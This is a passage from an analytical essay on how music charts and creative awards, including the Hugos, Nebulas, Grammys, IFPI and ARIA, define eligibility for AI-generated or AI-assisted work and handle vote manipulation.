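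Some of those readers worried that the method would also weaken works that many fans admired independently, since it treats matching ballots the same whether or not the voters coordinated. Others replied that independent fans may share one or two favourites but rarely a whole ballot, so their favourites would lose far fewer points. The second argument seems stronger, because the method reduces a work's points only while other works on the same ballots remain in the count.

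The Worldcon business meeting approved the change by 186 votes to 62 in 2015, and it took effect in 2017. Beale published a shorter list that year, and no category had more than one finalist from it. Neither campaign has returned. The new count probably helped, but by 2017 the Rabid Puppies had only an estimated 80 to 90 voters left, and two years of No Award results had given them little to show for their membership fees. File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* explains that members also attached an expiry clause, which required them to renew the method in 2022. The method was still in use in 2024. A similar clause would suit an AI rule, since the tools it covers may change within a year.

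E Pluribus Hugo, like a cap on streams, limits a group's influence without requiring anyone to prove manipulation, and it is no better than a cap at identifying AI-generated work.

### Exclusions in 2023 and false votes in 2024

A fair count does not protect an award from the people who decide which works are eligible. The organisers of the 2023 Worldcon in Chengdu, China, published nomination figures in January 2024 showing that they had ruled out several popular candidates as "not eligible" without giving a reason. These included R. F. Kuang's novel *Babel*, the fan writer Paul Weimer and the novelist Xiran Jay Zhao, a candidate for the Astounding Award for new writers, which Hugo voters also choose. The following month, Chris Barkley and Jason Sanford published leaked emails in which administrators had gathered notes on nominees' politics, including their comments on China.

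The Hugos' rulebook, WSFS's *Constitution of the World Science Fiction Society* (2024), sets eligibility conditions such as publication date and word count, but none concerning a writer's politics. It makes each Worldcon's committee "responsible for all matters concerning their Awards". A different committee runs each convention, so members angry about Chengdu's decisions had no permanent office that could reverse them. The only remedy came from outside the Hugo rules. Locus' *Complete 2024 Hugo Voting* (2024) reports that Dell Magazines, the Astounding Award's sponsor, asked for Zhao's eligibility to be extended by a year. Zhao won in 2024, and Weimer won the Hugo for fan writing.

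An AI rule would give a dishonest administrator an easier excuse to disqualify an entry. Anyone can check a publication date, but a claim based on suspicious style or a secret detector score is much harder to contradict. An award can reduce this danger by giving its reasons and letting the entrant respond.

The 2024 Worldcon, in Glasgow, checked eligibility more carefully than before. According to an account in File 770, researchers looked at up to twelve leading nominees in each category, in alphabetical order, and nobody researched a category in which they might be nominated. They passed doubts to a subcommittee, which alone made the decisions. The published results gave reasons for exclusions, such as a novel published in the wrong year and two podcasts that counted as professional publications.

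Some members wanted to make such a separation compulsory. A May 2024 proposal, published by File 770 (2024), would have required every Worldcon to delegate its authority over the Hugos to a subcommittee whose decisions the main committee could not revoke. The society's 2025 business agenda included an item on continuing a committee on Hugo administration and a separate one on generative AI (WSFS, 2025).

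The 2025 meeting also approved, subject to ratification in 2026, a rule for replacing finalists that administrators remove from the ballot. Under WSFS's *Business Passed On 2025* (2026), the replacement is the work eliminated last in the nomination count, with a few exceptions. This happens before members vote on the finalists, which avoids the Grammys' problem of 1990. An award can replace an ineligible work if it checks for AI use before its final vote, but it may have to leave the prize vacant if it checks only the winner.

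Glasgow's administrators accepted 3,436 final ballots and disqualified another 377, about a tenth of the total, as fraudulent or "not cast by natural persons". Most of the false votes favoured one finalist, whom the organisers did not name. The administrators removed these votes but left the finalist on the ballot, because they had no evidence that the finalist knew about the scheme. Unlike the Puppies, these voters had broken the rules, so the administrators could discard their ballots without changing how they counted everyone else's. Punishing a work for what its supporters do is risky, because a rival could buy obvious false votes to get it excluded.

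### Synthesizers, samples and computer animation

People who expect awards to accept AI often argue that synthesizers, samplers and computer effects also met resistance before they became ordinary. Some of the stories behind this argument are weak. One comes from Steven Lisberger, the director of *Tron* (1982), who said the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which gives the Oscars, refused to nominate the film for visual effects because it thought using computers was cheating. But a film can miss a nomination for many reasons. *Tron* was nominated for its costumes and sound, and in 1990 *The Abyss*, which featured a computer-animated creature made of water, won the visual effects award.

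The Grammys accepted the synthesizer quickly. Wendy Carlos's *Switched-On Bach*, an album of Bach played on a Moog synthesizer, won three Grammys in 1970, including one for an instrumental soloist. The instrument could play only one note at a time, so Carlos recorded the music line by line, and voters could see what the soloist had done even if the music sounded strange.

The Grammys were less consistent about sampling, which copies part of an existing recording into a new one. In 1991 MC Hammer's "U Can't Touch This", built on a Rick James song, won a Grammy for R&B songwriting, which James shared. The Grammys later confined songs with samples to the songwriting award for rap, then opened the other songwriting awards to them again in 2014. The Recording Academy's *63rd GRAMMY Awards Rule Changes* (2020) renamed an R&B album award and specified in its description that entries "may include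 samples". Awards could accept sampling partly because a sample has an identifiable source, whose writers can share the credit and the money. A song from an AI generator may draw on thousands of recordings, and nobody can list the writers who should share a prize for it.

The clearest case of an award excluding a new tool involved motion capture, which records an actor's movements and transfers them to a digital character. *Happy Feet*, which used it for dancing penguins, won the Oscar for animated feature in 2007. In 2010 the Academy added a sentence to the rules for that award: "Motion capture by itself is not an animation technique." To qualify, a film's character performances now had to be created frame by frame. Earlier that year *Avatar*, which relied heavily on motion capture, had won the Oscar for visual effects. The Academy did not object to the tool in general, but kept it out of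 a category that honours animators because an actor would be doing part of their job.

Awards have seldom given a tool its own category. The animated feature Oscar began in 2002, after computer-animated films had become successful, but hand-drawn films compete for it too, and *Spirited Away* won in its second year. The Grammys came closer in 1998 with an award for remixers, who rework other people's recordings. New categories are not hard to create. The Recording Academy (2026) added several for its next awards, including ones for Asian pop and traditional folk. But a category for AI-generated music would depend on entrants being willing to say that their music belonged there, and many might prefer to enter a more prestigious one.

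Carlos's synthesizer and motion capture still needed a performer, which is the usual argument against comparing earlier tools with AI. The argument applies less well to sampling. DJ Shadow made *Endtroducing.....* (1996) almost entirely from other people's records and played hardly any of the music himself. Listeners admired him for how he chose, cut and combined the fragments. The Academy's motion capture rule also weakens the argument, because it excluded a technique that had a performer.

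With earlier tools, somebody still did the work that the award was for, whether that was playing, writing or animating. This is still true when AI has a limited role. "Now and Then" won the Beatles a Grammy for rock performance in 2025. Software had separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old tape, but Lennon had sung the song. A song written by a person and sung by a generator would be eligible for a songwriting award but not a vocal one, under the reasoning that protected Diane Warren. If the generator also writes the words and music from a short prompt, no existing music category describes what the person did.

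Awards could eventually decide that directing a generator is a skill worth honouring. Visual effects artists once built models and painted backgrounds by hand, and their award survived when most of that work moved to computers. But judges could see that some computer artists were better than others using similar equipment. An award for prompting would need similar evidence that some people prompt better than others, because a better song might come only from a newer model or a thousand more attempts.

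## Drawing the line for music charts

A chart compiler who wants to exclude AI-generated music has to decide which parts of a recording people must have made. In January 2026, Sweden's rule on this was one sentence long. By the end of August, the record industry had six criteria and a set of definitions, and Australia had a national rulebook that used some of each.

### Two hits from before the definitions

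In autumn 2025 a country song called "Walk My Walk" reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The artist, Breaking Rust, was a fictional cowboy with an AI-generated persona, and according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*, his Instagram page never disclosed that he was AI-generated. The chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy, and ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reports that a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear there. Downloads sell for around a dollar, so one promoter could arrange that many purchases for about $1,000, although nobody has shown that anyone did. The song's success is weak evidence that country fans wanted AI music, but it drew attention to Billboard's lack of a rule against such music.

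Jacub had a much larger audience. His folk-pop song "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine") topped Spotify's Swedish chart in January 2026 and passed 6.3 million plays. IFPI Sweden, which compiles the country's official chart, left it out. Its chief executive, Ludvig Werner, said a "mainly AI-generated" song has no right to a place.

Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts* describes how a journalist, Emanuel Karlsten, found out who had made the song. He looked it up in the records of STIM, the Swedish music rights society, which listed five authors. Four had ties to Stellar, a Danish music publisher, and Stellar's website listed two of them as responsible for its AI visuals. Karlsten could identify the makers without analysing the audio because they had registered themselves as the song's writers.

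Stellar admitted using AI but denied that its staff had "just 'pressed a button'". It said experienced songwriters and producers had worked late nights, kept full creative control and used AI tools only as "assisting instruments". It also denied that its prompts had mentioned Albin Lee Meldau, a Swedish singer. When Karlsten asked whether Jacub existed, Stellar called him an artistic project and said the feelings in the music were real because they came from real people. It argued that anyone can generate a song that nobody plays, but that making several that many people return to is a different matter.

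This defence was somewhat persuasive because Sweden's rule was so short. *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts* (Milmo, 2026) used "partly", a milder word than Werner's "mainly". If people wrote the words and tune and chose between versions, while AI produced most of the sound, then whether AI "mainly" made the song depends on whether one counts hours, ideas or audio. Werner's sentence does not specify which.

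### IFPI's six criteria

On 29 July 2026 eleven record companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed common rules for charts. IFPI adopted them the next day. A recording that someone developed with generative AI can enter an official chart only if it meets all of these criteria:

1. Any generative AI service behind it is "properly authorised and lawful".
2. It is "substantially human made".
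3. It raises no concerns about manipulation.
4. It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights, which protect people's voices and likenesses.
5. Its release does not breach the terms of the AI service.
6. Streaming services and other outlets tell listeners about the AI use, in line with any applicable law or industry labelling standard.

IFPI's announcement lists the first three conditions at the top and all six only in the notes for editors, so many news reports mention only three. The other three can matter just as much. All six apply even to light uses of AI, so a band that adds one AI-generated harmony has to meet them all, while a band that uses no generative AI only has to follow the ordinary chart rules.

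Compilers must exclude a recording "where there is reason to believe" that it fails any of the criteria. This standard is low, because a compiler does not have to conclude that a voice is synthetic, and IFPI does not specify what counts as a reason or how strong it must be. A detector score, a rival's complaint or a singer's sudden change of style might each be enough. The standard for manipulation is even lower, because a recording fails if there is reason to believe that it raises concerns. This wording lets a compiler with a weekly deadline act quickly, but a musician who has kept no record of the sessions could lose a chart place on suspicion.

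IFPI immediately applied the principles to the charts it manages directly, which cover 28 markets, including Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa. It also listed 24 national charts, including those of Germany, France, South Korea and Australia, where it was working with its local groups to introduce the principles. Being on the second list meant that talks were under way, but it did not commit a chart to all six criteria, as Australia soon showed. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada are on neither list.

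### Who sang and who played

IFPI's principles do not define "substantially human made". The closest thing to a definition is the labelling standard that IFPI and seven other organisations had announced on 10 July. Under that standard, a track is "AI-Generated" if AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". ARIA, which supports the standard, reproduces its three examples: an AI-generated lead vocal, an AI-generated key instrumental performance, and music that came entirely from a prompt. An "AI-Assisted" track needs a human lead vocal and human players on the primary instruments.

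The examples are stricter than the general definition. An AI voice accompanied by a live orchestra may not be the primary portion of the recording, but it is enough to make the track AI-generated. This strictness helps chart compilers, who can ask who sang and who played instead of estimating how much of the creativity was human. If Jacub's voice was synthetic, his track would count as AI-generated under the standard, however much work Stellar put into it.

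The standard works less well for music with no singer. A techno track may consist of a bass line, a drum pattern and a dozen short sounds, none of them obviously the lead. The standard does not define "key" or "primary", so a producer who makes half of those parts with AI would have to guess which label applies.

### What Australia adopted and left out

ARIA announced its version of the rule on 25 August, to apply from the chart dated 31 August. It said it would use the July definitions to separate AI-generated recordings from AI-assisted ones.

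Under its code, ARIA excludes a recording if it "reasonably considers" that the recording's creation, distribution or consumption may break a law or undermine the charts' reputation, integrity or accuracy. The code gives four examples: recordings with manipulated or unverifiable sales, those that people did not substantially create, those that do not comply with AI labelling standards, and those that do not comply with the law. This test is easier to meet than the balance of probability, which ARIA uses to decide whether a company has breached the code, because ARIA needs only a reasonable view that the recording may break a law or harm the charts.

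ARIA has described the conditions in three different ways. Its announcement lists two, human creation and the absence of manipulation. An FAQ page from ARIA (2026) lists three, and the code gives four examples that are expressly not exhaustive. The announcement doesn't mention that a song can lose its place in the charts for not following the industry's labelling standard, which is officially voluntary.

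Reports also conflict on whether musicians must use a licensed AI tool. McNamara (2026) wrote in *ARIA Introduces New Chart Rules for AI-Generated Music* that AI-assisted music could chart "provided the technology used is authorised and lawful". ARIA's code does not include this condition, and ARIA states that it "has not applied that test to chart eligibility at this stage" because licensing between music and AI companies is still developing. The code also omits IFPI's criterion about the AI service's terms. A singer who adds backing vocals from an unlicensed generator can therefore enter the Australian charts, but not a chart that applies all six criteria.

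ARIA could still bring the licensing test back. It can amend the code at its sole discretion and has promised to review the question. It might not need an amendment, because if it came to believe that an unlicensed generator infringed copyright, it could argue that creating any song with that generator "may breach any law". Its annual awards already require an authorised tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia's official charts*.

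ARIA also listed uses of AI that are too minor to affect eligibility, including AI mastering, AI drum machines, short AI samples in the background, effects such as reverb, and AI-designed instrument sounds that a person then plays. Without these exemptions, the rule could apply to a large share of modern records. McGuirk reports in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* that Alexis Weaver, a composer who teaches at the Sydney Conservatorium, welcomed the rule but said it "can be quite hard to avoid AI tools".

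### Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer"

The Australian rule followed an argument about one song. Josh Fawaz, a DJ and producer from Queensland, released a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that became the most-played song on Australian radio, according to The Express Tribune (2026). It reached number two on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May. Other producers accused him of using generative AI without disclosing it. In June he replied to one of them on Instagram that he had used AI "as a tool" but it was "not that deep".

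Fawaz later added credits for AI-generated vocals and drums, The Music Network reported. ARIA then told CBC News that the track did not meet the new requirements "based on information provided by the artist", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*.

People wrote "Like a Prayer" in the 1980s, and Fawaz presumably chose the tempo, the arrangement and the final mix. But under the July definitions, an AI lead vocal is enough to make the track ineligible. The drums are harder to classify. ARIA tolerates AI drum machines, but in dance music the drums could well be a key instrumental performance. If Fawaz had sung the song himself over the same drums, ARIA would have had to decide whether to treat them as a drum machine or as a key performance.

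The case was also easier than most because Fawaz supplied the evidence. If he had stayed silent, ARIA would have had only other producers' suspicions and some audio that sounded odd to experts. Suppliers must now make a declaration about AI with every release, but ARIA relies mainly on that declaration, so another producer could leave it with the same lack of evidence by giving a false answer.

The exclusion is limited. The criteria apply to charts dated from 31 August, so they don't cover the song's peak in May. ARIA assesses albums track by track, so the other songs on Fawaz's album can still count if they qualify. He could also re-record the song with a human singer and drummer and submit the new version, which would start without the original's chart history.

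### The definitions applied to hard cases

The table assumes that nobody has manipulated the streams, that the recording breaks no law and that its makers label it correctly.

| Recording | Label under the July standard | ARIA's charts | IFPI's six criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the words and tune; AI sings them | AI-Generated | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| AI writes the song; a singer and band perform it | None | Probably eligible | Unclear |
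| A person sings lead over AI backing vocals | AI-Assisted | Eligible | Eligible if the tool is authorised and its terms allow release |
| Software separates a singer's voice from an old tape | Probably none | Eligible | Probably eligible |
| A person sings; AI turns the voice into an invented one | Probably AI-Assisted | Probably eligible | Depends on the tool and its terms |

ARIA treats separating a voice from other sounds as a minor technical use of AI, which covers restorations such as the Beatles' "Now and Then". A restoration would be harder to classify if half a verse were missing from the tape and software supplied it in the dead singer's voice. AI would then have generated part of the lead vocal, and neither ARIA nor the labelling standard specifies how much of a lead vocal a person must have sung.

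The last row may cause more trouble. ARIA counts a recording as AI-assisted if a tool materially changes a human performance, and its example is a singer's voice translated into another language. But a producer who sings badly could record a rough vocal and have AI turn it into the voice of a polished singer who does not exist. The result would sound much like a vocal that AI generated from text. ARIA could refuse such a track because it also requires the use of AI to be minor, but it would need the original vocal take to check the producer's account.

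### Labels without exclusion in the United States

On the day ARIA announced its rule, Billboard promised to identify which songs on its charts use AI. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) notes that AI-generated songs can still chart in the United States. Like the dagger on the New York Times bestseller list, Billboard's label marks an entry without removing it.

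Billboard has used Deezer's detector to work out which songs on its charts are AI-generated. It also expects to use a new system from its data supplier, Luminate. The system first flags songs and artists that seem likely to be AI-created, then checks them with audio matching technology (Luminate, 2026). It had identified thousands of items by August, but Luminate had not yet shown the tags to customers. The company promised to give customers access later in the year and to give artists and record labels a way to dispute incorrect tags.

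Luminate applies its "AI Generated" label only to "a fully AI-created track", while the industry's July standard applies the same label to any track with an AI lead vocal. Fawaz's cover could be classed as AI-generated in Australia and have no label in Luminate's database. A missing label also proves little, because Luminate has not screened its whole catalogue. It starts with popular songs and artists from 2023 or later, which is a sensible way to find the AI music that most people hear. But a song can top a small download chart with few streams, and Luminate may not check it for a long time.

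Billboard will also have to label songs whose makers deny using AI. "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, in August 2026. Stereogum described it as AI-generated. Fenix Flexin denied this, according to Complex's *Fenix Flexin Shuts Down Claims That AI Was Used for Rubberz*, but *Is this Billboard Hot 100 hit AI slop?* found that he had "done little to dispel" the accusations. People were suspicious partly because the song sounded so little like his earlier work. Wrongly labelling the song would harm him less than removing it from the chart, but it would still publicly imply that he had lied.

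### Britain and the other national charts

The Official Charts Company does not appear to have published its own AI rule, though it reportedly disqualified a song that many people associated with AI. In November 2025, "I Run", by the dance act Haven, reached number seven in the British midweek rankings but was missing from the final top 100. The Music reported the disqualification, citing people who follow the charts closely. The case does not establish that the company excludes AI-generated music, because the song had also disappeared from Spotify and Apple Music, and a rights dispute can also take a song off a chart.

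It is unclear how many of the 24 charts on IFPI's second list had adopted the principles by December 2026. Sweden was already excluding mainly AI-generated songs before the principles existed. Other compilers may follow Australia in adopting the human-creation test first and postponing the licensed-tools test. A song could then be eligible in one country and ineligible in another because of the tool used to generate a single backing vocal.

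### Songs that AI writes and people sing

In Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), Steve Canfield, a former professional composer, objects that the industry's July standard ignores lyrics and composition. He does not accept that labelling them was impractical, since Apple Music had introduced a tag for AI-generated composition, including lyrics, in March.

Canfield argues that the omission arose because the industry standardised the part it could check. A detector can examine a performance, but he says no test can show whether a person or a model wrote a second verse. This became a problem when "substantially human made" was adopted as a chart rule, because the phrase seems to cover the writing as well. He points out that Stellar defended Jacub by talking about human songwriters rather than the voice.

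His criticism is strongest against IFPI's principles, which leave the phrase undefined. A chart compiler could read it as either excluding or allowing a song that a chatbot wrote and a band performed. The position is clearer in Australia, because ARIA uses the July definitions, which do not cover composition. Some doubt remains because the July standard refers to the creative elements of "the recording", while ARIA's code refers to those of "the Title or Product". Most people would say that the words and tune are creative elements of a song.

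There is a reasonable argument for leaving composition out. Singles charts have always ranked recordings regardless of who wrote the song, and a rule on AI writing would depend almost entirely on songwriters admitting they had used it. But the result is uneven. A lyricist who cannot sing, and who uses an AI voice to perform a song that took months to write, is ineligible, while a singer who performs a chatbot's song after an afternoon's rehearsal is eligible and needs no label. This distinction makes more sense as a way to protect singers and musicians than as a way to celebrate human artistry, since writing a song takes at least as much artistry as singing one. The organisations behind the July standard mostly represent record companies and performers, which may have influenced the choice.

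ASCAP and BMI, which collect songwriters' royalties in the United States, and SOCAN, their Canadian counterpart, accept works that AI wrote in part but tell members not to register works that it wrote entirely. Canfield notes that nobody has reconciled this threshold with the one for recordings. A song with one line written by a person and the rest by AI could earn songwriting royalties, and if a person sang it, it could also enter the Australian charts without a label.

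### Who decides which tools are authorised

Another complaint about IFPI's first criterion is that it helps the companies that proposed it. Record companies decide whether to license their recordings to an AI developer, so if only authorised tools can produce chart music, they also influence which developers' customers can have a hit. They have leverage over the charts too. Complete Music Update observes that many chart compilers belong to record industry trade groups, have connections to them or rely on record companies as clients, and will presumably want to comply.

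The companies also have money at stake. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*, Warner settled its lawsuit against the song generator Suno in November 2025 and became its partner, while Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when they signed the July proposal. Udio, a rival generator, had deals with Universal, Warner and Believe, but not Sony. A chart rule that favours licensed generators makes these deals more valuable and gives developers without one a reason to sign.

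These deals also make the criterion hard to apply. IFPI does not say whether one major company's licence is enough to make a service "properly authorised". If it is, Suno may qualify through Warner even though Universal and Sony accuse it of mass copyright infringement. If every large rights holder must agree, Sony alone could keep songs made with Udio out of the charts by refusing a deal.

The companies reply that many AI-generated tracks come from tools whose developers used artists' music without permission, that charts should not celebrate the results, and that such tracks are often linked to streaming fraud. IFPI presents licensing as a route for AI into the charts, since musicians who use authorised tools remain eligible. This is a fair answer to the claim that the industry simply wants to ban AI. Musicians whose recordings were used to build a generator without consent or payment have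 good reason to resent losing a chart place to its output.

The reply is less convincing on the word "authorised". IFPI has a separate criterion for compliance with copyright law, so the licensing test matters most where the law does not require a licence, or where the courts have not yet decided whether it does. In those cases, the test gives record companies, through the charts, a licensing requirement they have not yet won in court. The argument about fraud also holds without a licensing test.

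The criterion about an AI service's terms adds to this influence by making eligibility for a national chart depend partly on a private contract. Complete Music Update explains that the major companies want AI music services to work as "walled gardens", where users can share their work only inside the service. A song shared outside one would break the service's terms and could not chart, even if its maker had paid for a fully licensed tool and sung the lead vocal.

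ARIA avoided most of these problems by leaving both criteria out. It also denies that its rule is anti-competitive, on the grounds that it published the standard, applied it to everyone from the same date and set up a disputes process. Those steps answer a complaint about unequal treatment, but not the complaint that the record companies' trade association has excluded a rival kind of product from a ranking that helps to sell records. ARIA's better defence is that its test depends on human performance, which an artist with no record deal can provide as well as a star can.

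### Separate charts for AI music

Some critics want AI-generated songs charted separately rather than removed. In December 2025, Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* urged Billboard to give AI songs their own charts, at least until their effect on musicians became clearer, and to disclose when AI had contributed half or more of a song. It quoted Willie "Prophet" Stiggers of the Black Music Action Coalition, who did not want AI-generated artists on the same charts as humans and compared labels for AI to the Parental Advisory stickers on albums.

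Romel Murphy, who manages the AI singer Xania Monet, has resisted this kind of separation. When the broadcaster iHeartMedia decided not to play AI-generated music, he called it "gatekeeping" against the 1.6 million fans who he said listened to Monet's song each week. Saving Country Music answered that those fans could still play the song wherever they liked. That is true, but a main chart also introduces a song to people who have never heard of it, and a specialist chart reaches far fewer of them. A column in the Miami Herald cites Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road", which Billboard removed from its country chart in 2019, as an example of how a chart's categories can define what counts as mainstream.

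At least one separate chart for AI music already exists. AI Musicpreneur describes a top 100 run by an organisation called SIQA, which requires entrants to disclose the tools and models they used, credit the human contributions and avoid cloning the voices of real public figures. Entrants have more reason to disclose AI use here than on a main chart, because doing so helps them gain a place. But, like a separate award category, the chart offers little to people who would rather compete in the main one.

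An AI chart would also attract manipulation. AI-generated tracks get few plays on Deezer, and many of those plays appear to be fake. On a chart of only these tracks, a small number of fake plays could change the order, much as a thousand downloads can on a small country chart.

A compiler could instead publish two rankings from the same data, one of everything people played and one of human-made recordings. ARIA similarly publishes charts of Australian artists alongside its country, dance and hip-hop charts. With both rankings, radio stations and labels could see how popular AI music was, and musicians could still compete for a number one that only people could win. The compiler would still have to decide whether "Rubberz" belonged on the second list.

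## Drawing the line for awards

Award organisers have more freedom than chart compilers to decide which human work matters to them, because they can honour the songwriter and turn down the singer, while a compiler has to accept or refuse the whole recording. Their rules differ so much that the winner of one award can be ineligible for another.

Their rules use five kinds of threshold, and each leaves the organiser with something different to find out.

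| Threshold | Examples | What the organiser has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Nebula Awards for science fiction and fantasy; Indie Game Awards | Whether anyone used AI at any stage |
| Minor-use allowance | Caine Prize for African Writing | What each AI tool did |
| Human-authorship minimum | Grammys; ARIA Awards; Oscars for acting and writing | How much people did of the work that the award honours |
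| Judges' discretion | Most other Oscars | Nothing at entry, but judges need to know how the makers used AI |
| Open entry with disclosure | Japan's Hoshi prize for short stories | Whether entrants have described their AI use truthfully |

Some of these facts are much easier for an honest entrant to show than others. A songwriter can offer drafts of a lyric as good evidence of having written it, but has no similar way to prove that they never used a chatbot.

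### The Nebulas' two rules in one day

SFWA, the science fiction and fantasy writers' association that gives the Nebula Awards, announced two AI rules on 19 December 2025. Under the first, a work was ineligible only if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had "wholly written" it. Authors who had used one at any point would disclose this when they accepted a nomination, and members would see on the final ballot how it had been used. SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025) left voters to decide whether to vote for such works.

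Many writers and fans were angry that partly AI-written works could reach the ballot. Jason Sanford, who had helped expose the Chengdu exclusions at the Hugos, argued that each such finalist would keep a story written entirely by a person off the ballot. He also thought a nomination would make AI writing look legitimate even if nobody then voted for the work.

Within hours the board had voted for a ban. Ristau (2025) told members in *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* that works written "either wholly or partially" by a language model were now ineligible. Authors still had to disclose any use of one during the writing process, but SFWA would now disqualify them for it. SFWA apologised three days later. The board had changed the rules after members began nominating works, although under SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards Rules* the board is supposed to make every attempt to avoid changes during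 that period.

The hurried rewrite left the rule with two tests, one broader than the other. The narrower test concerns works that a language model wrote, at least in part. The broader one disqualifies any work whose author "used LLMs at any point during the writing process". That could include a work whose author asked a chatbot what a tram ticket cost in 1920s Lisbon and then wrote every sentence alone. Authors also disclose their LLM use after they are nominated, when they have the most to lose by being frank. They can appeal the awards commissioner's ruling to a three-person rules committee and then to the board.

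The ban covers only the use of language models in writing, but the Nebulas now have a category for comics. Read literally, the rule would allow a comic with a human-written script and pictures from an image generator, which the angry members probably didn't intend.

Some book prizes have shorter rules against AI. Bath Novel Awards' *Prize terms and submissions information* requires that AI has not "originated, written or edited" a submission. The word "edited" could disqualify a novelist who accepted a comma suggested by an AI grammar checker.

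### Textures and book covers

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, won game of the year and best debut at the Indie Game Awards in December 2025. The Indie Game Awards bar generative AI, and the studio had agreed when it entered the game that it had used none. The studio then confirmed that it had used some AI art during production. The organisers withdrew both awards and gave them to the next-ranked games.

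The art consisted of placeholder textures that Sandfall left in the game at launch and replaced within a month. The organisers could justify the withdrawal by the AI art or by the incorrect declaration, and the declaration seems the better reason. But whoever signs for a studio may not know what every artist and contractor did over several years. A total ban is easier to comply with for a short story, which usually has one author who knows how it was written.

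The Ockham New Zealand Book Awards applied a similar rule to writers who had not used AI themselves. In 2025 they ruled out two works of fiction, Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train*, because AI had contributed to the cover designs. The publisher said the covers were already finished when the organisers added their AI rule that August.

If the aim is to protect livelihoods, it makes sense to include covers, because illustrators lose work when publishers use AI instead. But the penalty fell on two authors who were competing for a fiction prize and whose writing nobody had questioned. The organisers could have let the publisher supply new covers before judging began. That would have given an illustrator some work and kept both books in the competition.

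### Which uses count as minor

The Caine Prize wrote its rule after a dispute over its 2026 winner, whom it cleared of using AI. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports that the 2027 terms allow tools that check grammar and spelling but exclude AI-generated text, even if the writer has edited or rewritten it. The prize also bars stories translated by AI and, unlike the imaginary Harbour Prize, tells writers so before they enter.

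The distinction between correcting and writing is becoming harder to apply because the same program often does both. A grammar checker may correct a verb and then offer to rewrite the paragraph. A writer who accepts a rewritten sentence has arguably broken a rule against AI-generated text, even if the award permits grammar checkers.

Photography contests also have trouble drawing the line on retouching. LCE Group's *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy* (2026), written for a photography competition, allows cropping, colour correction and the removal of dust or blemishes, but bars changes that introduce "synthetic content not captured by a camera". These rules conflict, because software that removes a blemish has to fill the gap with skin the camera did not capture. The organisers would presumably accept that, but they might object if the same tool removed a person from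 the background.

Rie Kudan's novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* shows why the kind of AI use can matter more than the amount. It won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's main literary awards, in 2024. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Kudan consulted ChatGPT's output for the replies of an AI in the story. She first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, later put it at about one page in 143, or 0.7%, and kept the prize.

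By length, this was a minor use. But if any of ChatGPT's sentences survived in those replies, the novel would fail the Caine Prize's test, which doesn't allow even a small amount of AI text. That seems harsh, since the passages are supposed to sound like a machine. A percentage limit might be more lenient, but Kudan's two estimates differ by a factor of about seven, even though she had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. Most writers would struggle to give a more reliable figure.

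### The Grammys and the relevant human

The Recording Academy introduced its AI rule for the Grammys in 2023. Its chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., said at the time that the academy would not reward "an AI computer or someone who just prompted AI", MyJoyOnline reported. The academy has kept the main conditions since, and its list of changes for the February 2027 awards includes nothing on AI.

Under the Recording Academy's *GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), only human creators can win, and a work with no human authorship is ineligible everywhere. A work that includes AI material can compete if it meets two conditions:

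1. The human authorship must be "meaningful and more than de minimis". The academy defines de minimis as "so minor as to merit disregard".
2. That human authorship must be relevant to the category. A songwriting entry needs it in the music or lyrics, and a performance entry needs it in the performance.

Whoever made the AI material in a work cannot receive a Grammy for that part. Similarly, the writers of sampled music cannot be nominees.

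The relevance condition turns the academy's reasoning in the Milli Vanilli case into a general rule. A songwriter can still win for a song that AI sings, and a band can still win for playing a song that a chatbot wrote, which seems fair in both cases.

The rule is less clear for categories that honour several jobs at once. Record of the year goes to the artist, the producers and the engineers, and voters are supposed to consider the performance, production and engineering together. A record with an AI singer and a human producer has plenty of relevant human authorship. The rule would stop anyone from winning for the synthetic voice, but it does not settle whether the record can compete without an eligible singer.

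The Beatles' "Now and Then" is an easier case. The academy defines AI material as what AI *generated*, and the AI software only isolated a voice that was already on the tape. A contest that banned anything "edited" by AI might have to exclude the recording.

The minimum human contribution is low. Suppose a singer performs the chorus of a song and an AI generator supplies the verses. The chorus is more than negligible, so the song's eligibility depends on whether the academy, at its sole discretion, considers the chorus "meaningful". The academy can demand more information from whoever submitted the record, and it can revoke a Grammy if the entry broke the rules.

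### The ARIA Awards' higher minimum

The ARIA Awards would probably refuse that song. Their criteria, which The Music quoted in 2026, require that "a human is the primary creator" and that the human contribution is "substantial and meaningful". AI cannot be the "sole or central element" of an entry. ARIA said it had allowed limited uses of AI since 2025 and had changed the criteria this year to make clear that entrants cannot use unlicensed tools.

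Because ARIA's chart rules lack this last condition, a singer could reach number one in Australia with a song and be ineligible for an ARIA Award for it. Licensing has little to do with how much the singer contributed. ARIA is using the award to support its members' copyright claims. That is a legitimate aim for a trade association, but ARIA has mixed it with a test of artistry.

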